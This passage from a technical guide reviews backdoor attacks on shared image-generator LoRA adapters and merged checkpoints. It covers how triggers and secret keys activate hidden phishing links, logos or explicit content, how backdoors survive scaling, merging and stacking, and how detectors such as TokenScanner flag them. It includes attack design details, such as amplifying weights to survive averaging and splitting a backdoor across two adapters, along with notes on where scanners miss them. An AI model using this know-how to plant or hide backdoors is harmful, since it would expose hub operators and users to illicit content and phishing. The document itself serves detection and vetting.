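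The harm therefore falls mainly on hubs, which may be held responsible for the forbidden images. Chen and colleagues didn't test explicit targets on live services because their rules forbid such content, so it is still unknown whether the finished images would get past a hub's filters.

Besides spreading the backdoor through merges, which it often survives, ordinary users face two less obvious risks:

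- **Running a service.** Someone who offers the adapter through a chat bot or a small website takes the hub's place. A stranger with the key can generate forbidden images on that person's account.
- **A leaked key.** Any customer who buys the key can publish it. After that, everyone who has a copy of the adapter can produce the hidden content, including a child using a parent's computer.

These risks are real, but they differ from the "high-quality" case, in which the user gets the unwanted picture. In private use on one computer, a backdoor that needs a secret key and is never triggered by accident may never have any effect.

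### The effect of the scale factor

The scale factor controls the strength of both the backdoor and the advertised style. Chen and colleagues tested five adapters for each target at settings from 0.5 to 1.5. Here are three of those settings, with the accidental activation rate at the highest.

| Target | Success at 0.5 | Success at 1.0 | Success at 1.4 | Accidental activation at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
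| Phishing link | 0% | 98–100% | 80–100% | 14–48% |
| Brand logo | 32–54% | 90–98% | 94–100% | 2–10% |
| Sexual content | 2–24% | 80–98% | 94–100% | 0–10% |
| Bloody content | 8–30% | 94–100% | 36–100% | 0–6% |

The phishing link never appeared at adapter strengths of 0.5 or 0.6, and in one adapter its rate jumped from 4% at 0.8 to 98% at 1.0. Someone who checks an adapter at half strength, perhaps because the style looks better that way, could try the exact trigger and see nothing wrong.

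At adapter strengths above 1.0, the phishing link began to appear without its trigger. In the line-art adapter, the accidental activation rate rose from 2% at 1.0 to 66% at 1.5. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can therefore load the adapter at 1.4 or 1.5, include the activation word, generate a few dozen ordinary pictures and look for the same mark in several of them. A recurring web address is a warning sign, but poor image quality is not, because pictures tend to deteriorate at high strengths. Nobody has evaluated this as a detection method, and it would miss most of the other backdoors in the table.

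A low setting doesn't make an untrusted adapter safe. The adapter's effect depends only on the product αBA, so a file with BA twice as large has the same effect at 0.5 as the original has at 1.0. The uploader chooses both the stored weights and the recommended setting, so tests should include that setting and some higher ones.

### Rank and other base models

In Chen's tests, the phishing link rarely appeared with a rank-4 adapter but appeared in over 95% of images at rank 32. The logo also appeared more reliably as the rank increased to 32, and higher ranks added little. MasqLoRA achieved close to 100% success with ranks of 16 or lower. Many harmless adapters have ranks in this range, so rank doesn't distinguish a backdoored adapter from a harmless one.

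File size doesn't help much either. MasqLoRA's adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 28 million weights, compared with 11 million in Lyu's harmless one. But the seven harmless adapters that Chen's team started from ranged from 18 to 144 megabytes, so a two- or threefold difference in size is not unusual.

People often use an adapter with a different checkpoint from the one its maker used. Chen's team made all their backdoored adapters on the popular checkpoint DreamShaper, then tried the logo and the phishing link on seven others, with 100 pictures for each combination. The success rate was 94 to 100% on three checkpoints available on Civitai and 83 to 100% on four available on LibLib. These rates are high, though the abstract's "nearly 100%" slightly overstates the lower ones.

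The backdoor transfers for the same reason an ordinary style does. These checkpoints all descend from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so their weights and text vectors remain similar, and the adapter adds the same BA to each. Switching checkpoints therefore doesn't remove the backdoor. Chen's transfer tests didn't include the secret-key backdoors. Task injection might transfer less well because it matches a key to an explicit word within one particular set of weights.

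### Do older attacks work in adapters?

The two newest sources seem to disagree about whether older attacks work in adapters. Chen and colleagues fitted seven older or simpler attacks into adapters and found that almost none worked. The phishing link and the bloody content never appeared, and sexual content appeared in at most 2% of images. The logo appeared in 3 to 7%, no more than with clean adapters. PoisonLoRA reached 87 to 97% in the same comparison. Liu and Zhang, however, trained adapter versions of two older attacks, VillanDiffusion and Rickrolling, and found that they worked well on both normal and trigger prompts.

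Rickrolling wasn't among the seven attacks that Chen's team tried, so their results don't contradict the finding that it works in an adapter. That finding is unsurprising, because Rickrolling redirects a phrase in the text encoder, as MasqLoRA does. This avoids having to teach the model two conflicting things, which is why plain poisoning fails.

The conflicting results on VillanDiffusion can both be right, because the attack works in an adapter if the attacker has enough pictures and fails with 50. The original paper, *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), put the attack into a LoRA adapter of rank 4, using 833 pictures of Pokémon for one version and a larger collection of faces for another. In each case the adapter had to reproduce one fixed picture. Liu and Zhang used these original settings, with much more training data than ordinary adapters have. Chen's team gave the attack 50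 pictures and tried to make it produce logos, links and explicit content in varied scenes.

The comparison has gaps on both sides. Liu and Zhang trained 120 VillanDiffusion adapters, using five triggers and 24 targets, but they give no success rates, so "worked well" could describe a wide range of results. Chen's team says it tuned the older attacks' settings, but most of those attacks were designed for training whole models on large datasets, and a test with 50 pictures suits PoisonLoRA. Although the team's test fairly represents an attacker with little data, it is a poor basis for ruling out older attacks when vetting a file.

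Chou and colleagues also found an early form of the semantic conflict. They left the text encoder unchanged and compared ten triggers. The attack worked when the trigger moved the caption's vector far from its usual place, but when the vector barely moved, the adapter produced the target about equally often with and without the trigger. For example, "anonymous" worked well as a trigger in captions for faces but poorly in those for Pokémon. An attacker using this older method therefore needs an unusual trigger, or the target will also appear in pictures made without it.

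Their experiment also contradicts the published abstract of Lyu and colleagues, who call MasqLoRA the first backdoor attack to use the LoRA mechanism. A more accurate claim would be that MasqLoRA made a natural phrase work as a trigger in an adapter that keeps its advertised function. The triggers from older attacks, such as look-alike letters, emojis and strange words added to the end of a prompt, are still worth testing in adapters as well as checkpoints.

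### What a careful user could notice

Picture quality would not reveal a backdoor. In a blind comparison by Chen and colleagues, people preferred the backdoored adapter's pictures to the clean original's 40 to 60% of the time, which is close to chance. They also rated a backdoored and a clean picture about as similar in style as two clean pictures. The similarity study is narrow, since every prompt asked for a man playing soccer, but it doesn't support the idea that a backdoored adapter's pictures look slightly off.

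Repetition is easier to spot when somebody looks at twenty pictures side by side, because the phishing link always appeared in the same part of the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually garbles text, so the same readable web address in several unrelated scenes is strong evidence of tampering. A repeated logo is weaker evidence, and the user needs to compare the pictures with ones generated from the same prompts and seeds without the adapter.

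Another sign of a backdoor is a sudden change of subject, such as when adding an adjective to a prompt for a car produces a cat. To test for this, users can take a prompt that works and add a few common words, one at a time, including quality phrases, compliments, and words for clothing and mood. If the subject changes, they should rerun the same prompt and seed without the adapter. If the change disappears, the adapter caused it, though an odd training caption could be responsible instead of an attacker.

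The more an adapter is used, the more likely someone is to trigger a backdoor by accident. If this happens in 2% of pictures, a user has a 33% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 pictures and an 87% chance in 100. Most people would delete the strange picture, but someone vetting a file should keep it, along with the prompt, seed, scale factor and sampler, so that they can repeat the generation with and without the adapter.

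An ordinary user will see almost no sign of a well-made secret-key backdoor. The advertised style works, common words have their usual effect, and stray pictures may never appear. Guessing the key is impractical unless it is very simple. There are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, strings of eight lowercase letters and digits, and trying them all at one picture per second would take nearly 90,000 years.

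## Checking a merge

A merge can inherit a backdoor from any checkpoint or adapter used in it. Whether the backdoor still works depends largely on how the merge combined the weights, so it helps to start with the arithmetic.

### How much of each parent survives

The parents of a merge usually descend from the same base model. Each parent is then the base model plus a set of changes, and the merge mixes those changes. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, write a weighted average of checkpoints as

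M = θ₀ + Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the base model, the θᵢ are the parents and the wᵢ are their shares, which add up to 1.

The table follows a single weight that is 0.30 in the base model, 0.34 in a harmless parent P and 0.40 in a backdoored parent Q. The parents' changes are therefore +0.04 and +0.10. In the last two rows, Q's change comes as an adapter.

| Type of merge | Calculation | Result | How much of Q's change survives |
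|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.40 | 0.37 | 50% |
| Average with 70% P | 0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.40 | 0.358 | 30% |
| Adding a difference | 0.34 + (0.40 − 0.30) | 0.44 | 100% |
| Baking in an adapter at 0.8 | 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.10 | 0.42 | 80% |
| Summing two adapters at 1.0 | 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.10 | 0.44 | 100% |

People add a difference to give P something that Q has learned without averaging away what P can do. The formula is P + s(Q − R), where R is normally the model that Q was trained from. The subtraction removes whatever Q and R have in common, including any backdoor that Q inherited from R. A backdoor added to Q later passes to the merge at full strength if s is 1.

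Baking an adapter into a checkpoint makes its changes permanent, because the user no longer has a separate file to remove or a scale factor to turn down. An exact sum of adapters keeps each one at its own scale factor, but some tools combine the adapters' A matrices and B matrices separately. This adds the mixed terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither original adapter contained.

The stated proportions may not apply to the whole file. Many tools let the maker choose different proportions for different layers, and ComfyUI merges the denoising network and the text encoder in separate steps. A merge described as 50/50 may therefore contain one parent's text encoder unchanged. If that encoder had a Rickrolling-style backdoor, the backdoor would remain intact.

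### Half the change is not half the backdoor

A backdoor's success rate usually changes abruptly, not proportionally, as its strength is reduced. Chen and colleagues made a backdoored version of bichu, an oil-painting adapter, and tested it at different scale factors. The phishing link appeared in 0% of images at 0.6, 14% at 0.7, 72% at 0.8 and 100% at 0.9. A modest reduction can therefore disable a backdoor, while a slightly smaller one may hardly affect it.

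Averaging can thus disable a backdoor by accident. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 merges, each an equal average of two checkpoints, at least one of which had a backdoor. The models were small generators that take no prompt, so the trigger was a pattern in the starting noise instead of a word. The backdoor never worked in 10 of the merges, and in another it worked 0.2% of the time.

In the remaining three cases, the backdoor still worked 48 to 100% of the time. All three used BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging. In two of them, the merge also ruined ordinary pictures, with an FID of about 430 compared with about 50 for a merge of two clean models, so nobody would knowingly publish the result. The third is the most worrying because its backdoor still worked 48% of the time and its ordinary pictures were no worse than those of some other merges in the same test.

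An attacker can also prepare for averaging by making the backdoor stronger. If its changes to the weights are twice as large, an equal average of two models brings them back to normal strength. LoBAM, another attack on merged models, relies on amplifying the malicious part of the weights. But a stronger backdoor is easier to notice before anybody merges it. The phishing link, for example, began to appear without its trigger at high scale factors.

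*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes surviving a merge as a recognised aim of attacks on language models too. But those methods don't necessarily work on image generators. LoRATK, a language-model attack designed for adapters that people share and merge, was among the older attacks that failed in Chen and colleagues' image adapters.

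Some researchers merge models on purpose to dilute a possible backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also estimate how suspicious each parent's changes are in each part of the network, then shrink the suspicious ones towards a trusted base model. Their method left no working backdoor in any of the 14 cases. However, it worsened the FID of one merge from 248 to 340, and in the case they studied most closely, shrinking all the changes uniformly worked just as well and gave slightly better pictures. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dilution rather than from identifying the backdoored parent.

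Dilution also requires the weights to be averaged. Zhang and colleagues tried keeping both parents and combining their predictions during image generation. In four cases with two backdoored parents, one of the backdoors worked 93 to 100% of the time, although averaging the same parents' weights had reduced it to 0.2% or less.

### A backdoored adapter merged with a harmless one

Chen and colleagues merged the backdoored bichu adapter with a harmless one in three proportions. With equal weights, the secret key still produced sexual content in 80% of images. The rate was 46% when the harmless adapter had one and a half times the backdoored adapter's weight, and 88% when it had two-thirds.

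The merged adapter also drew sexual content without the key in 4 to 10% of images, compared with 0 to 6% for unmerged adapters. The 10% figure probably comes from 50 pictures, so it exceeds the unmerged range by only a few images. A user could easily mistake such an image for ordinary drift. The phishing link never appeared without its trigger in these tests.

Activation words had a large effect on how often the link appeared. At a ratio of 1:1.5, the trigger alone produced it in 29% of images, but adding bichu's activation word raised this to 75%. Adding only the harmless adapter's activation word gave 22%. A tester should therefore try the activation words of all the parents, including any that the merge's page leaves out. Activation words made little difference to the sexual content, which stayed between 46% and 53% at this ratio.

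### The chain of five merges

Chen and colleagues tested a chain of merges on Civitai. They merged a backdoored adapter with a harmless one, merged the result with another harmless adapter, and continued in the same way, with an "equal merge ratio" at each step. The logo and the phishing link still appeared in 100% of triggered images at every stage up to the fifth, with 100 images per test. The team didn't try explicit targets in the chain.

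If each merge were an equal average of two models, it would halve the original change, leaving (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, after five merges. But "five" may be the number of adapters rather than merges, because the paper's results start at two and it names five adapters, including the two that the team backdoored. In that case, four successive merges would leave about 6%, and a single equal average of all five adapters would leave 20%.

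None of these figures is consistent with a 100% success rate. At a strength of 0.5, the phishing link never appeared, and the logo appeared in at most about half of images. The team tested no lower strengths, but there is no reason to expect a backdoor to work better at 0.05.

The paper and its appendices don't give a formula for the merges. The success rates don't support averaging, though two details suggest it. The glossary describes merging as "Weight Interpolation", which normally means averaging, and the ratios in the two-adapter test (1:0.66, 1:1 and 1:1.5) correspond to shares of 60%, 50% and 40%. The next table compares the merges with the same backdoored adapter used alone at the strength that averaging would leave. The figures for the link are for prompts that include bichu's activation word.

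| Ratio, backdoored to harmless | Strength after averaging | Link: alone at that strength | Link: in the merge | Sexual content: alone at that strength | Sexual content: in the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0.66 | 0.6 | 0% | 99% | 24% | 88% |
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 0% | 98% | 8% | 80% |
| 1:1.5 | 0.4 | Not tested | 75% | Not tested | 46% |

A plain average can't account for these differences. The team may have added the harmless adapter to the backdoored one at full strength, or averaged the two and then doubled the result. Doubling would give the backdoored adapter strengths of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. At those strengths, the backdoored adapter by itself produced the link in 100%, 100% and 72% of images, close to the 99%, 98% and 75% in the merges.

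The same explanation probably applies to the chain, especially since generation services let users load several adapters together, each at its own strength. If so, the chain shows that adding harmless adapters on top of a backdoored one doesn't disable it. This is still serious, because people often combine adapters this way, but it isn't evidence that a backdoor survives repeated averaging. The abstract's "remixed more than 5 times" also goes beyond the tests, which stop at five.

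### Several backdoors at once

Loading several adapters at once, often called stacking, is another form of addition. Lyu and colleagues stacked up to four MasqLoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the CLIP score, which is higher when pictures match ordinary prompts better.

| Adapters loaded | Objects: success | Objects: CLIP score | Styles: success | Styles: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
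| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

The object backdoors, such as one that produced a cat for "cool car", hardly interfered with one another. The style adapters, which hid explicit and violent content, lost more of their effectiveness as backdoors, and their ordinary images got worse when just two were merged.

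Every adapter in these stacks had a backdoor, and Lyu and colleagues give no results for four harmless adapters. The loss of quality may come from loading too many adapters, which is a familiar problem, so poor pictures from a stack are weak evidence of a backdoor. The table also doesn't show how well a backdoor would work if its adapter were stacked with three clean ones.

### Adapters that are harmful only together

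*LoRango* (2026) describes an attack that splits the hidden behaviour across two adapters, so checking each one separately reveals very little. Each adapter works as advertised on its own, but loading both alters the generated image. The prompt needs no trigger, because adding the second adapter activates the attack. In general terms, one adapter leaves a faint pattern in the network's intermediate calculations, and the other contains opposing changes that cancel out unless that pattern is present.

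The paired adapters produced the target in 97.9% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL when loaded together, but in 2.8% to 4.6% when loaded separately. Combining adapters from different pairs almost never triggered the attack. When four unrelated adapters were added to a matching pair, the success rate stayed between 87% and 99%. The attack also worked in 95% of images on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% on Flux, but each was tested with only 20 images.

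Checking the adapters separately can still help a little. The harmless versions of these adapters never produced the target, so a rate of 2.8% is a small clue. Someone who generated 100 pictures with one of the adapters would have about a 94% chance of seeing the target at least once, but would still have to recognise it as more than an ordinary failure.

A direct test uses the same prompt and seed four times: with neither adapter, with the first, with the second and with both. *LoRango* uses a formula of this kind to isolate the effect of the combination:

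interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither.

Suppose an unexpected object appears in 98% of pictures made with both adapters, 3% with only the first, 4% with only the second, and none with neither. The interaction is 98 − 3 − 4 + 0 = 91 percentage points. Harmless adapters normally interact a little too, for example when two styles clash, but a large interaction that always produces the same unrelated subject is not normal.

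Users can run this test on the few combinations they use, but a hub can't test every combination. With 10,000 adapters, there are about 50 million possible pairs.

However, the attacker must persuade people to combine two particular files, perhaps by publishing them as a matching character and costume. Everyone who combines them will see the target in nearly every picture, so complaints should follow quickly. A checkpoint with both adapters merged in at full strength would show the target just as often, so it should draw complaints quickly too.

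### Explicit content that nobody meant to pass on

Merges can also spread explicit content without an attacker. Suppose checkpoint X is openly made to generate nudes of adults. One person averages X equally with a landscape model and publishes the result without mentioning X. Another person does the same with a portrait model. A third person, who wants a general-purpose generator, averages the two new files.

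The final merge is 50% X, 25% landscape model and 25% portrait model. X contributed more than any other ancestor, but the page doesn't include its name or purpose, even though the third person may have reported both parents honestly.

Repeated merging doesn't dilute X here because both parents contain it. Averaging generally weakens changes found in only one parent and preserves changes the parents share. If three parents have changed a weight by +0.08, +0.10 and +0.12, the average change is +0.10. If only one of them has changed it by +0.10, the average is about +0.03. Merging therefore tends to weaken a backdoor that only one parent has, but preserve a tendency that many related checkpoints inherited from a common ancestor. So a merge of many popular files can be fairly safe from any one file's backdoor and still draw nudity that nobody asked for.

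The maker can easily miss the problem. Many people habitually put words such as "nude" in the negative prompt, and preview pictures made that way will look fine. A user who leaves the negative prompt empty may get nude images, so a merge is worth testing with ordinary prompts for clothed adults and no negative prompt.

### Comparing a merge with its parents

If the recipe is complete, the best check is still to repeat the merge and compare the weights. If the maker has named the parents but not the proportions, a program can estimate them by finding the p and q that best fit

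M − θ₀ = p(P − θ₀) + q(Q − θ₀).

Three weights are enough to show how this works. The table gives each file's change from the base model.

| Weight | P | Q | Expected with p = q = 0.5 | Actual merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Second | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Third | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.015 | +0.05 |

The first two weights fit an equal average exactly, but the third doesn't. Across millions of weights, many differences like this would point to another parent, a baked-in adapter or further training. Each layer should be fitted separately, since the maker may have used different proportions in each. The fitted shares also show whether the merge averaged its parents (about 0.5 each) or added them (about 1 each). The fit can't detect an undisclosed ancestor that is already inside P or Q.

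The pictures need a comparison too. The tester uses the same prompts, seeds and settings for the base model, each parent and the merge, then counts how often the unwanted content appears. These invented rates, from 200 pictures per file, show how to read the results:

| Base | P | Q | Merge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 30% | 14% | The merge inherited the content from Q |
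| 1% | 1% | 1% | 14% | An undeclared parent, an extra step or an interaction between P and Q |
| 1% | 1% | 30% | 1% | The merge diluted it, at least at this strength |
| 12% | 13% | 12% | 13% | The content comes from the base model |

Plain prompts may miss a backdoor, so if someone has reported a trigger for one parent, the tester should also try it on the merge, together with that parent's activation word.

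A diluted merge that tests clean may not stay clean, because a later user can strengthen what remains of a backdoor. A merged adapter can be loaded at a scale factor of 2, and a merged checkpoint can be strengthened with θ₀ + 2(M − θ₀). For the weight in the first example, this gives 0.30 + 2 × (0.37 − 0.30) = 0.44, which restores Q's full change along with P's. Testing at this strength could therefore expose a backdoor that an equal average had suppressed, though this is an inference from the arithmetic and is unproven as a detection method. After five rounds of averaging, the tester would need to multiply the merged change by 32, and the images would become unusable at a much lower factor.

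If one parent appears to be backdoored, the maker can rebuild the merge without it and give its share to the base model. Giving that share to the remaining parents would strengthen any backdoor they contain. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases with two backdoored parents, reducing the suspicious parts and then scaling the shares back up to 100% left a backdoor that worked every time, while returning the missing share to the base model removed it. For the weight above, this gives 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.32, which keeps half of P's change and none of Q's.

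## Scanning the weights for hidden behaviour

The comparisons so far need a parent file, a recipe or a suspected phrase. Someone vetting a new LoRA adapter often has none of these, but can still calculate how its weight changes respond to any word without generating a picture. TokenScanner, which Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, does this for every token in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

### How TokenScanner searches an adapter

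The program needs the adapter, its base model and a collection of harmless adapters for comparison, but it doesn't need the trigger or the target. By contrast, defences that inspect prompts one at a time, such as the one in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), can react only after somebody types the trigger.

A scan has five steps. ΔW stands for the change BA that the adapter makes to a matrix.

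1. The program puts each token into four short prompts, such as "a photo of [token]" and "a landscape containing [token]". The base model's text encoder turns the token into a vector h.
2. In every cross-attention layer, the program multiplies h by the changes to the key and value matrices. The token's score is the median of ‖ΔW_K h‖ × ‖ΔW_V h‖ over all layers and prompts.
3. If the adapter changes the text encoder too, the program also measures how far the adapter moves each token's vector.
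4. It then calculates one number for each part of the adapter. For the U-Net, it divides the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the twenty highest. For the text encoder, it takes the largest movement of any token.
5. It ranks these numbers against those of harmless adapters that change the same parts, and uses the higher ranking if there are two. An adapter that ranks above about 90% of the harmless ones gets flagged.

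The ratio in step 4 measures how concentrated the response is on a few tokens. If the top twenty tokens all have the same score, the ratio is 5/20 = 0.25. If five tokens score 10 and the next fifteen score 2, it is 50/80, or about 0.63. The program uses five tokens instead of one because a trigger also raises the scores of its neighbours. For example, a backdoor triggered by "fashion" may also respond to "fashionable".

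Besides a verdict, the scan produces a list of the highest-scoring tokens, which a tester can try in prompts.

### Why a trigger stands out

Each training picture changes a matrix slightly. For picture i, the change is −η δᵢhᵢᵀ, where η is the step size, δᵢ is the error signal for the layer's output and hᵢ is the trigger token's vector. This vector varies with the words around the token, so Liu and Zhang split it into a constant part and a variable part, hᵢ = h̄ + εᵢ. After n pictures with the trigger in their captions, the changes add up to

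ΔW ≈ −η(Σδᵢ)h̄ᵀ − ηΣδᵢεᵢᵀ.

The variable parts point in different directions and tend to cancel out, so the first term dominates. The adapter's response to any token with vector h is then roughly

‖ΔW h‖ ≈ η‖Σδᵢ‖ × |h̄·h|.

The response grows as h gets closer to h̄. If h̄·h is 0.9 for the trigger and 0.1 for an unrelated word, the trigger's response is nine times as large. When Liu and Zhang put the trigger into a larger share of the training captions, it generally ranked higher.

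The derivation applies equally to a legitimate activation word, because that word also appears in many captions. A high score alone therefore doesn't make a token suspicious, and a tester should first check whether the token is the advertised keyword or a closely related word. The other candidates still need testing, because a trigger can contain the activation word, as "cool car" does.

The derivation doesn't cover PoisonLoRA's secret-key version, which calculates the weights directly instead of training on pictures. TokenScanner still caught it every time in the main test, which makes sense because the altered matrices have to respond strongly to the key's vector, however the attacker produced them.

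### Results on 1,680 adapters

Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on 840 popular adapters from public hubs and 840 backdoored adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The backdoored set covered four attacks in a total of seven versions, with 120 adapters per version. TokenScanner flagged 811 of the backdoored adapters (96.55%) and 92 of the public ones (10.95%). A trigger token was among the top five candidates in 99.4% of cases.

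| Attack | Part changed | Adapters caught | Trigger token ranked first | Trigger token in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, objects | Text encoder and U-Net | 100% | 74% | 99% |
| MasqLoRA, styles | Text encoder and U-Net | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, everyday word | U-Net | 96% | 83% | 98% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret key | U-Net | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | U-Net | 80% | 87% | 98% |
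| Rickrolling, both versions | Text encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the tokenizer split a trigger into several tokens, finding any one of them counted as a success. A tester may therefore find only part of a trigger and have to work out the rest, although fragments often activate the backdoor too.

VillanDiffusion accounted for 24 of the 29 misses. Its triggers usually still appeared in the top five words, so the list can be useful even when the program doesn't flag an adapter. Using the single highest score instead of the ratio would have caught every VillanDiffusion adapter, but Liu and Zhang rejected this option because these adapters had much more training data than ordinary ones. The extra data raised all their scores, so the program would partly have been detecting training set size.

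A scan took about 0.4 seconds for an adapter that changes only the U-Net and 3.4 seconds if it also had to cover the text encoder, excluding model loading time. At the slower speed, scanning 10,000 adapters would take about nine and a half hours on one machine.

### Controls and other base models

A detector can appear to work because the backdoored adapters in a test share an irrelevant trait, such as their rank or training settings. To rule this out, Liu and Zhang trained harmless adapters with the same settings as the backdoored ones, 120 for each attack. TokenScanner flagged none of them. The secret-key version of PoisonLoRA had no such control because it edits an existing adapter.

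The 10.95% false-alarm rate measured on public adapters is a better guide to the rate on a hub than that zero, because adapters from one research team are more uniform than those from thousands of hobbyists. The 10.95% could be slightly too high, since a flagged public adapter with an undiscovered backdoor would count as a false alarm.

Hubs also need the scanner to work on newer base models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper on screening for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), examined 63,288 image adapters on a large hub. Of the adapters whose base model was known, 69% were for Flux, 19% for SDXL and 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

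Liu and Zhang ran a smaller test on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two generators that use transformers. They tried two secret keys and two look-alike letters as triggers. At a false positive rate of 10%, the scan found every backdoor except those triggered by one key, which resembled a password. That key raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, so the response was no longer concentrated on five tokens. Using the top 1,000 tokens instead of the top five solved the problem, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know to make this change. They report no results for Flux.

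The scan also examines tokens one at a time. A backdoor triggered by a combination of two ordinary words, or by a meaning that people can express in many ways, may not make any single token stand out. A LoRango-style adapter pair has no trigger word for the scan to find.

The same calculation can work on a full checkpoint if the tester first subtracts the base model's weights. Liu and Zhang tested this only with a version that inspects individual prompts, so it is unknown how well scanning the full vocabulary works on checkpoints.

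### Ten backdoors among 10,000 adapters

The effect of an 11% false positive rate depends on how many adapters have a backdoor, which nobody knows. Suppose 10 in 10,000 have one.

TokenScanner would catch about 10 of the 10 backdoored adapters (0.9655 × 10), but it would also flag about 1,090 of the 9,990 harmless ones (0.1095 × 9,990). Fewer than 1% of its roughly 1,100 alarms would be correct.

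Liu and Zhang also tried a stricter threshold, which flags an adapter only if it ranks above about 95% of the harmless reference adapters. It caught 84.29% of the backdoored adapters and flagged 5.24% of the public adapters.

| | Usual threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapters caught, out of 10 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Harmless adapters flagged, out of 9,990 | 1,094 | 523 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 1.6% |

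The stricter threshold halves the number of false alarms and misses about one more backdoor, but more than 98% of the alarms are still false. Another option is to put each token into one prompt instead of four. In the main test, this had a 95% detection rate and an 8.21% false alarm rate, which would mean about 820 false alarms with hardly any loss in detection.

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. That would take a better detector and a much larger reference collection, because the threshold is a percentile of the harmless adapters' rankings. Liu and Zhang used 200 reference adapters in total, which is too few to locate the top 0.1%.

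A clean result is more informative. In this example, the chance that an adapter has a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 26,000 if a scan at the usual threshold doesn't flag it. This estimate applies only to backdoors like those in the test, and an attacker who knows how the scanner works may use a different kind.

An individual can respond to an alarm by picking another adapter. A hub that removed every flagged file would wrongly remove more than a thousand honest uploads, so it has to use the scan to decide which adapters to examine further. The word lists make this manageable because five candidates for each of 1,100 adapters give 5,500 tokens to try in image-based tests, instead of the whole vocabulary for each adapter.

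### Detectors that learn from known backdoors

Another approach is to train a classifier on the weights of adapters known to be harmless or backdoored. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a detector of this type, originally designed for language models, and reports accuracies of 98 to 100% on adapters for Meta's Llama 2.

It did much worse on image adapters. Chen and colleagues trained it on 200 harmless adapters and 200 with PoisonLoRA backdoors, then tested it on 100 others, half of them backdoored. Accuracy was at most 84% when the backdoors had the same target as those in training. With new targets, it was 62 to 78% in the settings that worked.

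When given only the changes to the query matrices, the detector flagged nothing and so scored 50%. This makes sense because the queries come from the image, while PoisonLoRA's trigger acts through the keys and values.

In the settings that worked, the detector caught all 50 backdoored adapters in each test, including those with new targets, although Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker could probably evade it by choosing a new target. Its only mistakes in these tests were false alarms. An accuracy of 84% therefore means that it flagged 16 of the 50 harmless adapters, a false positive rate of 32%. With new targets, the rate was 44 to 76%. Among 10,000 adapters with 10 backdoors, even the 32% rate would produce about 3,200 false alarms, nearly three times as many as TokenScanner would. The tests used different adapters, so the comparison is rough.

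Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used a simpler classifier on language-model adapters. They reduced the changes in each of four attention matrices to five statistics, giving 20 numbers per adapter. The classifier made no mistakes on new adapters for three families of language models. They didn't test it on image generators, and PEFTGuard's results are a good reason not to assume it would be as accurate there.

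Both detectors also need backdoored adapters to train on. Researchers can make these for published attacks, but not for attacks that are still unknown.

### Comparing pairs of words

The paper that introduced MasqLoRA also proposes a way to look for it. Lyu and colleagues expect attackers to prefer common words as triggers, so they suggest pairing common words with the adapter's advertised subject. For each pair, the tester calculates how similar the two phrases are with and without the adapter loaded, and looks for a steep drop in similarity when it is loaded.

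Here is an invented example for a sports-car adapter:

| Pair | Similarity in base model | Similarity with adapter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "car" and "red car" | 0.94 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| "car" and "old car" | 0.93 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| "car" and "cool car" | 0.95 | 0.35 | −0.60 |

The last row shows the kind of drop already described for MasqLoRA. Lyu and colleagues found this drop in both the text encoder and the U-Net. They call it a possible basis for automated audits but give no threshold, detection rate or false positive rate.

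The method has no proven advantage over TokenScanner for detecting MasqLoRA, as TokenScanner caught all 240 MasqLoRA adapters in its test. It could be more useful where a trigger consists of two words that are unremarkable on their own. Testing every pair of tokens in the vocabulary would take about 2.4 billion comparisons, so the tester has to guess which words matter. Pairing 1,000 common adjectives with one advertised subject takes only 1,000 comparisons, but the tester's guesses would probably not include a secret key or a look-alike letter.

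The tester also has to make the comparison at the right point in the model. PoisonLoRA leaves the text encoder unchanged, so the text vectors are exactly as similar as before. Only a comparison after the key and value matrices could show a difference.

### What an adapter was mainly trained to draw

Hub operators also want to know whether an adapter's main subject matches its description. Three methods from 2026 are meant to check this using the weights or the model's internal calculations.

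In October, Qiu and colleagues published SCOPE, a method for scanning adapters without generating pictures. For each relevant matrix, it finds the two input directions to which the adapter responds most strongly and searches for words that match them, joining tokens where necessary to form names. It combines these words into prompts, keeps the ones that match best and varies them over 100 rounds.

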